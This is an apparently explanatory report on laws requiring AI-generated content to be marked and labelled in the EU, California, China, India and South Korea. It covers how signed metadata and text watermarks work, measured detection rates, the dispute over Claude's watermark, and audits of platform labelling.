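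The main exemptions depend on what a system does, not on who made it. Companies do not have to mark translations, grammar corrections, or output that stays within a closed business environment with safeguards against misuse. Open-source systems have no general exemption. Cost alone does not excuse a company from complying, though authorities may consider it when deciding what is proportionate. Existing systems had until December 2, 2026 to comply, four months longer than new ones, which gave established products a brief advantage.

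The Act usually caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the cap is whichever is lower. A company with €5 million in revenue therefore risks a fine of at most €150,000. California's SB 942 goes further by covering only providers whose systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. That threshold is hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their developers cannot easily count the people who run them privately.

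Open-weight developers also have less control over marking. A company that runs a model on its own servers can mark everything the model produces, but someone who downloads a model can often delete the step that adds the mark. Some open-weight developers are very large companies, so this disadvantage depends more on how a company distributes its model than on how large the company is.

### Who controls the standard and the detectors?

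The coalition behind C2PA, the standard for signed metadata, began in 2021 with Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, Intel, Arm and the image-authentication company Truepic. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024. Anyone may use the standard royalty-free, but the coalition manages the list of authorities whose certificates mark a signature as trusted. Its leading members therefore learn early of changes to the standard and have a say in them, which they could use to favour methods they have already built.

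A dominant company may not need that influence. In 2018 Google and Facebook had not joined the advertising industry's standard for passing on visitors' consent, so websites had to send each of them a separate signal. Johnson and colleagues found that websites still strongly preferred them.

Individual companies such as Anthropic control watermark detectors more tightly, because recognising a mark usually requires its maker's key. The Code requires signatories' detectors to work together, which should reduce this control but could also favour whichever company's method becomes the common one.

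### Relying on a large provider's marks

A business that builds a product on someone else's model may have marking duties, and the model's maker can help it meet them. In *Anthropic's new watermarking could let AI businesses outsource EU compliance*, Borak (2026) reported in August that Claude's marks could serve this purpose, but she did not say how many customers had used them this way. Faegre Drinker advises businesses to settle in their contracts who will handle marking and detection, which suggests that lawyers expect such arrangements.

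This would help small companies that build on a large provider's model, since they would avoid most of the fixed cost. It would hurt small companies that compete with that provider, because a cautious customer might choose the model whose compliance work was already done. Website owners seem to have reasoned similarly about their suppliers in 2018. Customers might also hesitate to switch models later if they had to repeat the legal and technical checks.

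Publicly available tools limit this advantage. Software for adding C2PA metadata is free, and Google has published the code for SynthID's text watermark, so small developers don't have to invent either method. They still have to pay for certificates, testing, documentation and running a detector. Regulators could reduce some of these costs, as the CPSC did for wood and textiles. They could test a published watermark once and accept it from any small developer that used it unchanged. They would still need to check that it worked on different models, but that would probably cost less than having every developer prove its own method.

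## What do the AI marking and labelling laws require?

Laws on AI-generated content can place duties on the company that makes an AI system, the organisation that publishes its output, the online platform that carries it, and the maker of the camera that records genuine pictures. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act binds AI companies and publishers. California binds AI companies, platforms and camera makers, while China binds AI companies, platforms and app stores.

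### Providers and deployers under Article 50

A company that makes an AI system, called a provider, must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark what its system generates. The European Commission's *Article 50*, the official text as amended, requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the state of the art. This wording gives a company a defence when its marks fail, but it also makes the duty stricter as the technology improves, without any change to the law.

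Source code and output that only machines read don't need a mark. But Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that plain-language documentation isn't exempt just because it accompanies code. Summaries and substantial rewrites need a mark too. According to Faegre Drinker, the Commission added the exemptions for translations and closed business settings only in the final version of its guidelines, on July 20, 2026, less than two weeks before the duty took effect.

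A deployer, which uses an AI system professionally, must tell people when it uses the system to detect their emotions or sort them by biometric traits. It must also label deepfakes. People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. A deepfake is AI-made or altered image, audio or video that closely resembles real or plausible people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Footage altered to make an actor look younger counts, but ordinary special effects in a film probably do not. Obviously artistic or satirical works need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work.

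Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics or health. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text's substance, not just its spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Freshfields notes that the Code of Practice asks deployers to document their review arrangements, but not each review. An authority may therefore find it difficult to prove that a website published AI-generated text without reviewing it.

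Private individuals have no labelling duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money this way counts as a deployer, so a professional fraudster is supposed to label his fakes. He is unlikely to do so, just as spammers rarely put the required "ADV" in their subject lines. In both cases, the law depends on the provider marking the content and on somebody checking for the mark.

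### Deadlines and fines

The deployers' duties and the marking duty for new systems have applied since August 2, 2026. Existing systems had until December 2, but only for marking. Images, audio and video made before August 2 don't have to be marked retroactively. For public-interest text, the duty depends on the publication date, so an article generated in July and published in September needs a label unless an editor has taken responsibility for it.

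For a company with worldwide revenue of €10 billion, the Act's 3% cap allows a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, can also impose daily penalties on a company that defies an investigation or order. These can reach 5% of average daily revenue, or about €1.4 million for the same company.

### The Code of Practice

The Code, which the Commission published on June 10, 2026, turns Article 50's general wording into specific measures. According to DLA Piper (2026), no single marking technique could meet all four of the Act's criteria for content that might circulate online. Signed metadata follows a published standard that many programs can read, but taking a screenshot removes it. A watermark is part of the picture, but usually only its maker's detector can recognise it. The Code therefore generally requires both techniques. It accepts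 a single technique for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata, and for systems built into a closed physical product.

The Code's rule that watermark detectors must work together is meant to spare people from trying each one in turn. Signatories can comply by

- using a common access method that sends each query to the right detector,
- putting a readable signpost in the content that names the detector,
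- running a shared detector with other signatories, or
- finding another solution that works about as well.

The drafters made this requirement stricter from draft to draft while relaxing others. The first draft would have made deployers distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content, but the final Code dropped that rule. It instead offers three EU icons, which deployers may replace with equivalents. In user tests in several countries, people noticed and understood the icons much better when they included a word such as "modified".

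According to Reed Smith, the Commission judged the Code adequate on July 8, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. A signatory can therefore use the Code to demonstrate compliance anywhere in the EU. But signing does not guarantee that a company complies, and authorities can still investigate whether it carries out the Code's measures.

If the Commission considers a code inadequate, it can issue binding common rules on marking and labelling without a new Act. Because it has found this Code adequate, it would presumably have to reverse that assessment before using this power. The Code has therefore made stricter, binding rules less likely for now, at least until it is reviewed or there is clear evidence that the marks don't work.

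By November 18, 2026, 266 organisations had signed, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers' list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It does not include Midjourney, xAI, ElevenLabs, Stability AI or Amazon, all of which have offered tools for generating images, video or voices. These companies may comply in other ways. The total overstates how many AI companies have joined, because firms that sell marking and detection tools can also sign the providers' section.

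### A delay and a ban in the same law

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before Article 50 took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave existing systems their extra four months to start marking. The Commission had proposed six. The amendment also postponed the Act's much heavier duties for "high-risk" systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

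The same law prohibited "nudifier" tools, which make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions took effect on December 2, the day the extra time for marking ran out. A company may not offer a system intended for these purposes, or a general system without reasonable safeguards that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) put the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark.

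Article 50 therefore didn't stop legislators from banning some AI tools outright. This is only modest evidence against crowding out, because labels do little to reduce the harm these tools cause. A fake nude image humiliates its subject even when everyone who sees it knows it's fake. In the carbon-tax experiments, crowding out occurred when people saw the weak measure as a remedy for the same problem, and few legislators could have seen a watermark as a remedy for fake nudes. Fraud and political deception would be a better test, since labels are supposed to reduce both.

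The AI Act's labelling rules do not seem to have contributed to the ban either. Legislators agreed on the ban before Article 50 applied, and they justified it by the spread of nudifier tools and the harm to victims, without mentioning any failure of marks. The rest of the Act did make the ban easier to write, because legislators could add it to the existing list of prohibited practices and use the same authorities and the highest level of fines.

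### California's two bills

California's legislature considered two marking bills in 2024. The narrower one, SB 942, became the AI Transparency Act that September. It applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. These providers must put a hidden disclosure in their output, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. A provider that licenses its model must require licensees to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it.

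The broader bill, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 3211, had no size threshold. It would have required watermarks "as difficult to remove as possible", banned websites from hosting generative systems without them, and made large platforms label everything users uploaded. It also covered makers of cameras and other recording equipment. In *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the wording could cover a graduate student's model for predicting DNA sequences. Developers of open-weight models could not have kept the required public database of potentially deceptive output, because they cannot see what people generate. The bill would also have required users to acknowledge at the start of every conversation that they were talking to a chatbot, which Ball compared to Europe's cookie notices. The Assembly passed the bill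 unanimously, but it died in the Senate.

Several of its ideas returned a year later in AB 853, another Wicks bill, which amended the AI Transparency Act. From January 1, 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check for marks that follow an established standard and let users see what the marks contain. They may not knowingly strip these marks where keeping them is technically feasible. Websites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer systems that omit the required disclosures. Camera and phone makers must let buyers mark genuine recordings on devices first produced for sale in California from 2028 onward.

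AB 853 also delayed the providers' original duties from January 1 to August 2, 2026, the day Article 50 took effect. California therefore extended its deadline and widened its law in the same bill, as the EU did with its Omnibus.

This is some of the best evidence so far that a modest AI labelling law can make a stronger one easier to pass. AB 853 reused SB 942's definitions and penalties, and its duties for camera makers rely on SB 942's concept of a hidden disclosure. But Wicks had proposed regulating platforms and cameras before SB 942 passed, so the idea did not come from that law. AB 853's duties are also weaker than those in AB 3211, a 2024 bill. AB 853 requires platforms to report marks they find, while AB 3211 would have made them label every upload, including those without a mark. Legislators amended SB 942 before it took effect, so they could not have learned from enforcing it.

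The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, which is small by European standards. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. Courts could find several violations at once, but a large company might still find it cheaper to pay than to redesign its products.

### China, India and South Korea

China has required labels on some AI-generated content since January 2023. New measures took effect on September 1, 2025, together with a compulsory national standard that specifies how to apply them. AI services must put hidden labels in the metadata of their files, and visible or audible labels on content that might mislead people. Platforms must read the metadata and tell viewers when content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and, if so, check how the apps label it. Users can ask for output without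 a visible label, but they must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

The Chinese measures cite the 2023 rules' article on labels to specify which content needs a visible label. Capacity building should produce this kind of reuse, and the measures also set much more detailed duties for platforms. But the same internet regulator led work on both sets of rules and did not have to win over a divided legislature, so the sequence may offer little evidence on whether weak laws help stronger ones pass in democracies.

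India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026. Tools that create synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and take technical steps to check the answers. A draft from October 2025 would have required the label to cover at least 10% of an image, or the first 10% of an audio clip. The final rules dropped that figure. They also gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. The main sanction is that a platform can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts.

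South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and to label its output. An invisible mark can be enough for ordinary output, but realistic deepfakes need a label that people can clearly recognise. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

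| Law | Who must act | Main sanction | How the rules have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers | Fine of €15 million or 3% of revenue | Four-month delay for existing systems; wider exemptions in the final guidelines |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large providers; platforms and hosting sites from 2027; camera makers from 2028 | $5,000 per violation per day | Delayed by seven months, then extended to more companies |
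| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and app stores | Penalties under other laws | Stricter and more detailed than the 2023 rules |
| India's platform rules | Platforms and content tools | Loss of protection from liability | Label-size rule dropped from the draft; faster removal required |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI businesses | Fine of 30 million won | Fines suspended for at least a year |

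### Who can enforce Article 50?

National authorities are the main enforcers in the EU, and many were set up late. Only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for enforcing the Act by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The deadline was August 2025. Poland's authority began work on October 28, almost three months after Article 50 took effect (凤凰网科技, *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026).

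The AI Office is in a stronger position. The Commission calls the Office's role under Article 50 limited, but the Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. These systems include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the Office oversees the sources of much of the AI-generated content that people see. The Omnibus specifies that the Office can demand access to a system, inspect a company's offices, make a company's commitments binding and recover the cost of its investigations. The law also provides for adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

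Drafting the Code also built some expertise. One working group of companies, academics and civil society organisations dealt with marking and another with labelling, and the AI Office commissioned studies from outside experts. Signatories promise to test their marks before releasing a system and to keep records of how they comply (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Authorities could use those records to set the numerical thresholds for robustness that Article 50 lacks. The Commission also planned two task forces of signatories for September. An earlier code for general-purpose models already had a task force, which held its fourth meeting in July (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

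A shortage of capacity has already weakened other parts of the Act. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, depending on the type of system, and legislators gave missing technical standards and the late creation of national authorities as reasons. A law that takes effect in stages can prepare regulators for its stricter parts, but only if governments hire the staff and write the standards in time, which they did not do here.

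No enforcement case over missing marks was publicly known by December 5, 2026, three days after the marking duty began to apply to existing systems. Common technical standards for marking were still unfinished, so some companies could not be sure which methods an authority would accept. Anyone can complain to the AI Office about a system it supervises. If the Office finds a violation, it must publish its decision, including the company's name and any fine.

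## How reliable are the marks that these laws require?

An authority needs to know how well a good mark works before it can judge whether a company has complied. The two main techniques are signed metadata and watermarks. Signed metadata gives a clear result while it stays attached to a file, but it is easy to lose. A watermark stays in the content, but a detector can only estimate the probability that it is present, and for short texts the estimate is often too uncertain to use.

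### How signed metadata works and how it gets lost

When an AI system makes a picture, Content Credentials (C2PA) work like this:

1. The system writes a short record of which program made the picture and when.
2. It calculates a "hash" of the picture, a short code that changes if any part of the picture changes, and adds this to the record.
3. The company signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
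4. A checking program recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and uses the certificate to verify the signature.

If someone has altered the picture without updating the record, the two hashes differ and the check fails. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record, so the file keeps a history of changes. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the picture since, but the record may still be false.

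The file stores this record alongside the picture. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so the new file doesn't include the record. Converting the picture to another format also loses the record if the program copies only the image. Anthropic lists screenshots, re-saving and format conversion among the ways its files can lose their metadata, and people do all of these without meaning to hide anything. Someone who finds a picture with no record can't tell whether it lost one or never had one.

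A watermark in the picture itself can fill part of this gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reported that OpenAI partnered with Google in May 2026 to add the SynthID watermark to OpenAI's images. Google designed SynthID to survive screenshots, resizing and compression. But *Watermarks Without Verification*, by Nemecek and colleagues, points out that when a file has both metadata and a watermark in its text, editing can leave the two contradicting each other. The paper calls for the Code of Practice to include guidance on how companies should prevent or detect this.

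### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to the probabilities it gives to every possible next word. In the simplest kind of watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine a group of favoured next words, which the model becomes slightly more likely to pick. The group changes at every step, so the model doesn't overuse any particular word and a reader notices nothing. A detector with the same key recreates the group for each step and counts how many words in the text were favoured.

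Google's SynthID method, on which Claude's watermark is based, works a little differently. The model draws several candidate words, and the key determines which one it uses. In Anthropic's example, either "grey" or "overcast" could follow "The weather today was cold and". Normally a random number would determine the choice, but with the watermark the key does. The detector still measures how often the words match the key, so the arithmetic is similar.

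Let n be the number of words the detector counts, g the number from the favoured group, and γ the share of favoured words expected by chance. The test is

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of favoured words above what chance would produce. The denominator is the typical size of random variation, so z measures how surprising the text would be if it had no watermark.

Suppose a detector counts 130 favoured words in a 200-word text, where half would be favoured by chance. Then z = (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2. If someone rewrites half of the text, the 100 remaining words contain about 65 favoured ones and the 100 new words about 50. The total falls to about 115 and z to about 2.1, below a threshold of 4.

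That example assumes the rewritten words are all in one block. Scattered edits do more damage. The key uses the preceding words to decide which next words to favour, so changing one word also spoils the count for the words just after it. In the model that Delbianco and colleagues use, each word's score depends on that word and the four before it. If an editor changes a tenth of the words at random, only 59% of the scores (0.9⁵) keep their signal.

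| Text (invented figures) | Words | Favoured words | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Watermarked, unedited | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| Half rewritten in one block | 200 | 115 | 2.1 |
| A tenth of the words changed at random | 200 | 118 | 2.5 |
| Half rewritten in one block | 800 | 460 | 4.2 |

Greater length can compensate for editing. An 800-word text with half its words replaced scores as well as an untouched 200-word one. The mark's strength also depends on how much choice the model had. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one sensible continuation, so the key cannot affect the choice. Facts, calculations and computer code therefore carry a weaker mark than an essay of the same length.

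### What a small error rate means

With a threshold of 4, the detector would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 32,000. A threshold of 2 would catch the half-rewritten text above but also flag about one unmarked text in 44.

These errors add up when a platform checks everything its users post. Suppose it checks 10 million documents, of which 1 million came from a watermarked model, and its detector flags 39% of the marked texts and 1% of the others. It would flag 390,000 documents correctly and 90,000 wrongly, so nearly one flag in five would be wrong. If only 100,000 of the documents were marked, it would flag 39,000 correctly and 99,000 wrongly, so most of its flags would be wrong. A threshold of 4 would reduce the false flags to about 300, but the detector would also miss more marked texts.

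OpenAI gave this problem as one reason for not releasing a text watermark it had built by 2024. The public can't make the same calculation for Claude. GeekWire noted in August 2026 that Anthropic had published neither a false-positive rate nor the number of words its detector needs. In September, Nemecek and colleagues wrote that no company had disclosed how it calibrated its detector.

### What researchers have measured

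No public tool could test Claude's watermark, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the published version of SynthID on two models that anyone can download. Each model answered about 500 ordinary questions and 364 programming problems, with and without the watermark. The researchers set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. The 39% in the example above is their result for passages of 200 tokens.

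| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose recognised at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose recognised at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Separation of marked from unmarked prose (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Separation of marked from unmarked code | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Programs that worked, with the watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that worked, without it | 61.4% | 63.8% |

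Nobody had edited these texts, yet at 200 tokens, the length above which the Code of Practice requires a watermark, the detector missed three in five. For code, it did little better than guessing, partly because the programs were short and more than a quarter of them were identical with and without the watermark.

These are the most useful measurements since the law took effect, but they may understate how well Claude's detector works. Anthropic may use a stronger setting, and the researchers scored texts by a simple average rather than with the detector Google also provides, which is trained to detect the marks.

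Editing makes detection harder still. In a computer simulation, Delbianco and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in watermarked texts. Their detector recognised 24% of the texts with 200 scored words and 90% of those with 3,200. It returned "inconclusive" for most of the shorter texts. But when the researchers tuned it on unedited text and then used it on text with 15% of the words changed, it wrongly reported "not supported" for at least 80% of watermarked documents. A company that tests its detector only on unedited output could make the same mistake without noticing.

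Studies disagree about how well a watermark survives rewording. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek and colleagues detected the watermark in none of the reworded texts in their small test. But one of the five originals had also failed, and the other four scored at most 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52, so even a slight loss was enough to fail. GeekWire described research in which similar watermarks remained detectable after people had thoroughly paraphrased the text, if the text was long enough. Both results are plausible, because a long text can lose most of its signal and still have enough left to detect. But a determined person can remove the watermark from a text of any length.

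### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Anthropic applied its marks worldwide in August 2026 because it had no lasting way to limit them to Europe, so the EU's rule also affected writers in countries with no such law. Anthropic says that a detected mark shows that Claude probably processed the text at some point but is "not fully conclusive", and that the lack of a mark doesn't show that a person wrote it.

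The most persistent complaint was that the watermark would mark human writing as machine-made. Axios warned that press officers who used Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases could put an AI signature on them. The risk depends on how many words Claude chooses. Suppose it corrects 50 words in a 1,000-word essay, and 65% of the words it chooses are favoured, as in the earlier example. The essay's z would be below 0.5, far too low to detect the watermark. If Claude translates the whole essay, z is about 9.5. So the complaint is mostly wrong about proofreading but right about translation and heavy rewriting, where the wording is Claude's even though the ideas may all be the author's.

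This hurts people writing in a second language most. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* gives the example of a researcher who asks Claude to put hard-won ideas into fluent English. The paper would carry the same watermark as an essay that a student generated and handed in unread. A journal or university could not tell from the watermark which kind of text it had received.

Other users said the watermark made Claude's writing worse. 404 Media objected that "grey" and "overcast" are different words, and that a human author might have many reasons to prefer one. A human might, but without the watermark the model would still have used a random number to choose between them. The tests on downloadable models support Anthropic. The watermark changed their prose no more than running the model a second time did, and the largest drop in code performance was about three percentage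 points on one model.

The dispute over privacy is harder to settle. Anthropic says the mark can't identify a user or organisation. Nemecek and colleagues explain that a company could give each customer a different key, then trace a text to a customer by finding which key matches. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but no outside test could rule it out. To check, an independent auditor would have to inspect how the company manages its keys.

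In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), Lilian Edwards, an internet law scholar and honorary professor at the University of Glasgow, gave a mostly favourable assessment of Anthropic's watermark. She considered it a good-faith effort that was reasonably effective and commercially practical. Article 50 exempts standard editing from the marking duty, but she pointed out that companies may still mark edited text. She argued that the rule would be almost useless if only wholly machine-written text could carry a mark. She also thought that a tool for removing the watermark broke no rule in the AI Act, though it might break Anthropic's terms of service, and that the tool's existence didn't put Anthropic in breach of the Act.

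She was less confident about marking laws in general. She expected ordinary people to accept the marks and unscrupulous people to evade them, as spammers had evaded compulsory labels. She worried most about how courts and platforms would use the results. A lawyer could treat a missing watermark as evidence or dismiss it, whichever helped the client, and a platform might start to treat marked text as suspect or even untrue. According to a UK parliamentary briefing she cited, no major platform was yet filtering content by watermark.

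Edwards's distinction between ordinary and unscrupulous users seems right and matters for judging the law. Most people won't bother to remove a watermark, so a newspaper can still use one to tell that a long, lightly edited article probably passed through Claude. Watermarks offer much less protection against fraud, where messages are often short and the sender has a good reason to remove the mark.

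### How many systems mark their output?

The best count of how many image generators mark their images predates the EU's requirement to do so. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used systems and found adequate watermarking in only 38% of them. Repeating the count now would show how much practice has changed under the law. Several of the largest companies mark their images, and The Next Web reported that C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026. But members don't necessarily mark anything, and the outlet called adoption uneven.

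Fewer companies mark text. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic followed in 2026. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, note that OpenAI reportedly held back its text watermark partly because it might have led people to use ChatGPT less. A legal duty should help with this problem, since a company that marks its text loses fewer customers if its competitors must do the same. But Monash Lens expects unmarked text to remain available from companies outside the EU's reach and from models that people run on their own computers.

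Companies also have little reason to make their marks better than the law requires. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday argued in 2025 that a company can gain a good reputation at low cost by announcing a watermark, without letting outsiders check how well it works. They called this "symbolic compliance". Anthropic's case fits only partly, because it lost some customers by announcing its mark and it published the mark's limits. But outsiders still can't check its claims about how well the mark works.

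### Where the weakness lies

The main weakness of marks on text is technical. Even if every company complied in full, detectors would miss many short passages, most code, and anything a determined person had reworded. Marking works better for images, because a watermark can survive some of the ordinary handling that strips metadata. The larger problem with images is that anyone who wants an unmarked picture can use a system that doesn't add marks.

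Marks are also less useful when few people check them. Anyone can read an image's metadata with free software, but Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, reported that Claude's text detector was still closed to most people on November 20. Wider access would help mainly with long texts, because the detector's results on short ones are unreliable.

It is too early to say whether enforcement is weak, but the Code makes enforcement harder. The passage Edwards quotes lets signatories choose which malicious uses count as "plausible real-world threats" when they test their marks. An authority that thought a watermark was too fragile might first have to argue that the company had tested it against the wrong threats.

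### Can a "state of the art" clause make the duty stricter?

Because Article 50 refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", the duty can become stricter as techniques improve. The European Commission expects the signatories' task forces to advance the state of the art, and it could then add any progress to the Code during its regular reviews. The Code also lets companies restrict access to text detectors only until sufficiently reliable ones become established, so better detectors would automatically lead to wider access.

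The clause can also loosen the duty. The Code generally requires two marks only because no single technique is good enough yet. If one became good enough, companies would have a strong argument for dropping the other. If tools for removing marks improve faster than the marks do, the law will require less because less will be feasible.

Feasibility also limits how strict the duty can become for text, because no text watermark can survive every attack by a determined person. Better techniques could still make watermarks detectable in shorter passages and more likely to survive ordinary editing. But a clause limited to what is feasible can't require a text watermark that stops determined fraudsters, so a law with that aim would need a different kind of rule.

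The phrase "generally acknowledged" creates a further difficulty. A method that one company keeps to itself isn't generally acknowledged, and a company that publishes a better one may raise the standard it has to meet. Authorities therefore need independent measurements. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compared current methods with the Act's four criteria and found none that satisfied them all. It also found that researchers had hardly considered what interoperability should mean for text, and without an agreed test nobody can show that the state of the art has advanced.

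Companies could easily produce some of the missing evidence. Nemecek and colleagues want them to publish matched samples of output with and without the watermark, and to disclose how strongly they apply it and whether they switch it off for predictable text such as code. They say this wouldn't make the mark easier to remove. Delbianco and colleagues propose a certificate listing the text lengths, languages and kinds of editing for which a company has tested its detector, with the error rates for each. If several companies published results in this form, an authority could treat the best results as evidence of what is feasible and ask the other companies why their marks did worse.

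## Do AI labels reach people and change what they believe?

Most people never run a detector. They learn that a video came from an AI only if the platform showing it reads the mark and displays a label. The label helps them only if they notice it and draw the right conclusion. Each step sometimes fails, and the labels people do see change their beliefs by a few percentage points, sometimes in the wrong direction.

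### Where the mark gets lost

In 2025 the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it carried Content Credentials naming Sora, and posted it on eight social platforms. The Post found that no platform kept the credentials or let users read them, and only YouTube indicated that the video was artificial.

The online publication Indicator ran a much larger test that autumn. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram improved.

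Some of these failures came from mismatched formats. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not check the metadata field that Meta uses. Pinterest read OpenAI's signed metadata but missed Google's, although both companies use the C2PA standard. Viewers may therefore see no label even when an AI company marks everything it produces.

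*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test run on September 21, seven weeks after Article 50 took effect. The researchers made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools, posted them on four platforms, and checked for labels a day later.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
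| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

The two tests used different tools, so most of the changes are hard to interpret. Instagram's improvement looks real, because in September it labelled all five files that came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. The new law may have contributed, but platforms were changing their systems anyway. YouTube, for example, had introduced its own AI detector in May.

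The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Of the 23 they missed, 18 carried a machine-readable mark that the researchers could find with free tools. In this test, platforms caused most of the failures by not acting on marks that AI companies had added.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act doesn't require platforms to label AI content that their users post. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires the largest platforms to reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to elections. It lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to do so, but doesn't require them. California's duties for platforms don't begin until January 2027.

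Even when a platform applies a label, the label can be easy to miss. Of the AI labels Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram, 40% appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. On YouTube, 18% did, while TikTok and X showed every label directly.

### Deepfakes on real accounts

Test uploads show how platforms treat users who leave the marks in place. To study other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in late August and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 they had found with search terms such as "war", "storm" and "politician", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to just under 50%. The deepfakes in the full sample of 500 had a median of 160,000 views.

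The number of deepfakes was probably higher, since the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation. Platforms had put AI labels on five posts in which the researchers saw no clear signs. But the 33% is weak evidence of how well Article 50 works, because some of the posts were up to three years old and existing AI systems did not have to mark their output until December.

An earlier audit by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found labels on about half of the AI content in TikTok's search results in 2025 and on 23% of the AI content on Instagram, though the Instagram figure came from just 13 posts. The people who posted the content added most of those labels. Platforms now add a larger share themselves, which matters because people who intend to deceive are unlikely to label their own posts.

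Platforms also mistakenly label genuine photographs as AI-generated. Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with the vaguer "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal against such a label.

### Political advertisements in 2026

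Political campaigns know when they have used AI, so they could disclose it without any watermark or detector. But by October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI in the 2026 US midterm elections, and more than 70% of them carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

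The true share without disclosure may be even higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and looking for AI visuals. These methods easily find ads that disclose their use of AI but can miss subtle ones that don't.

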